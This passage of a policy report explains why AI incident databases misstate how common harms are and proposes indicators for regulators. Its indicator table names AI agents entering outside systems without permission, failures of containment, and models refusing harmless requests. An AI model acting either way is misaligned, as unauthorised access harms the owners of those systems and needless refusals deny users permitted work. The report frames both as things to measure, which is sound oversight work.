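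Abraham and colleagues, who include the database's founder, compared it with an official record. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision within ten days. From January 2019 to February 2025, the database recorded at most four self-driving incidents a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions a month. The two series were only weakly correlated (0.12, where 1 is a perfect correlation). The researchers also used each source to classify months by how the risk was developing. The classifications agreed 15.3% of the time, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

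The mismatch arises partly because the database also covers other states and Teslas under human supervision. Even so, it is a strong reason not to judge a law by press coverage. The average self-driving incident took 170 days to reach the database, so the latest months will look safer than they were.

California's record has another advantage: companies must also report how many miles their cars drive, so the incident rate can be calculated. The database's count stayed flat from late 2020 to late 2024, while incidents per million miles appeared to fall, though the fall was small enough to be due to chance.

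Deepfakes have no equivalent of mileage, so Abraham and colleagues used the popularity of deepfake software on GitHub as a substitute. They concluded that the risk had risen in March 2022 and stayed high. They also found that a TikTok policy of August 2020 had reduced the risk, but this finding is doubtful because the database contained hardly any deepfake incidents at the time.

It is also unclear what counts as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a failure that recurs, or that harms many people through the same model, should be counted once or many times. Grok's thousands of images could count as one incident or thousands, and that choice could reverse a trend in the number of incidents.

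The databases are still useful for finding new kinds of failure and for reading about individual cases in detail, but they cannot show how common a harm is or whether a law reduced it. Headlines can mislead readers about this. In early 2026 the AI Incident Database published a blog post about deepfake fraud, and four days later a Guardian headline called it a "study".

### Indicators to start collecting now

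A government could begin with six figures:

| Indicator | Divide by | What it helps to show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Times an agent entered an outside system without permission | Agent runs with a live internet connection | Whether containment is improving |
| Days from the event to discovery, and from discovery to telling the victim | Not needed; use the median and the slowest cases | Whether monitoring and reporting rules work |
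| Incidents missing from company reports | All incidents found in a random sample of logs | How much of a rise in reports is real |
| Dangerous replies to simulated users in crisis | Simulated conversations that the developer has not seen before | Whether a new chatbot version is safer |
| Failures that recur after a company says it has fixed them | All fixes the company has announced | Whether investigations lead to lasting change |
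| Harmless requests that a model refuses | A fixed set of harmless requests | What the safeguards cost users |

The delay figures are useful even when incidents are rare. A regulator could see within a year whether delays like those in the Medicare case were getting shorter. It should also record how serious each incident was, because otherwise a fall in trivial incidents could hide a rise in dangerous ones.

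Officials need a baseline from before a law takes effect, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Officials could still ask developers to apply the same definitions to their 2026 logs, but should ask soon because developers may delete those logs.
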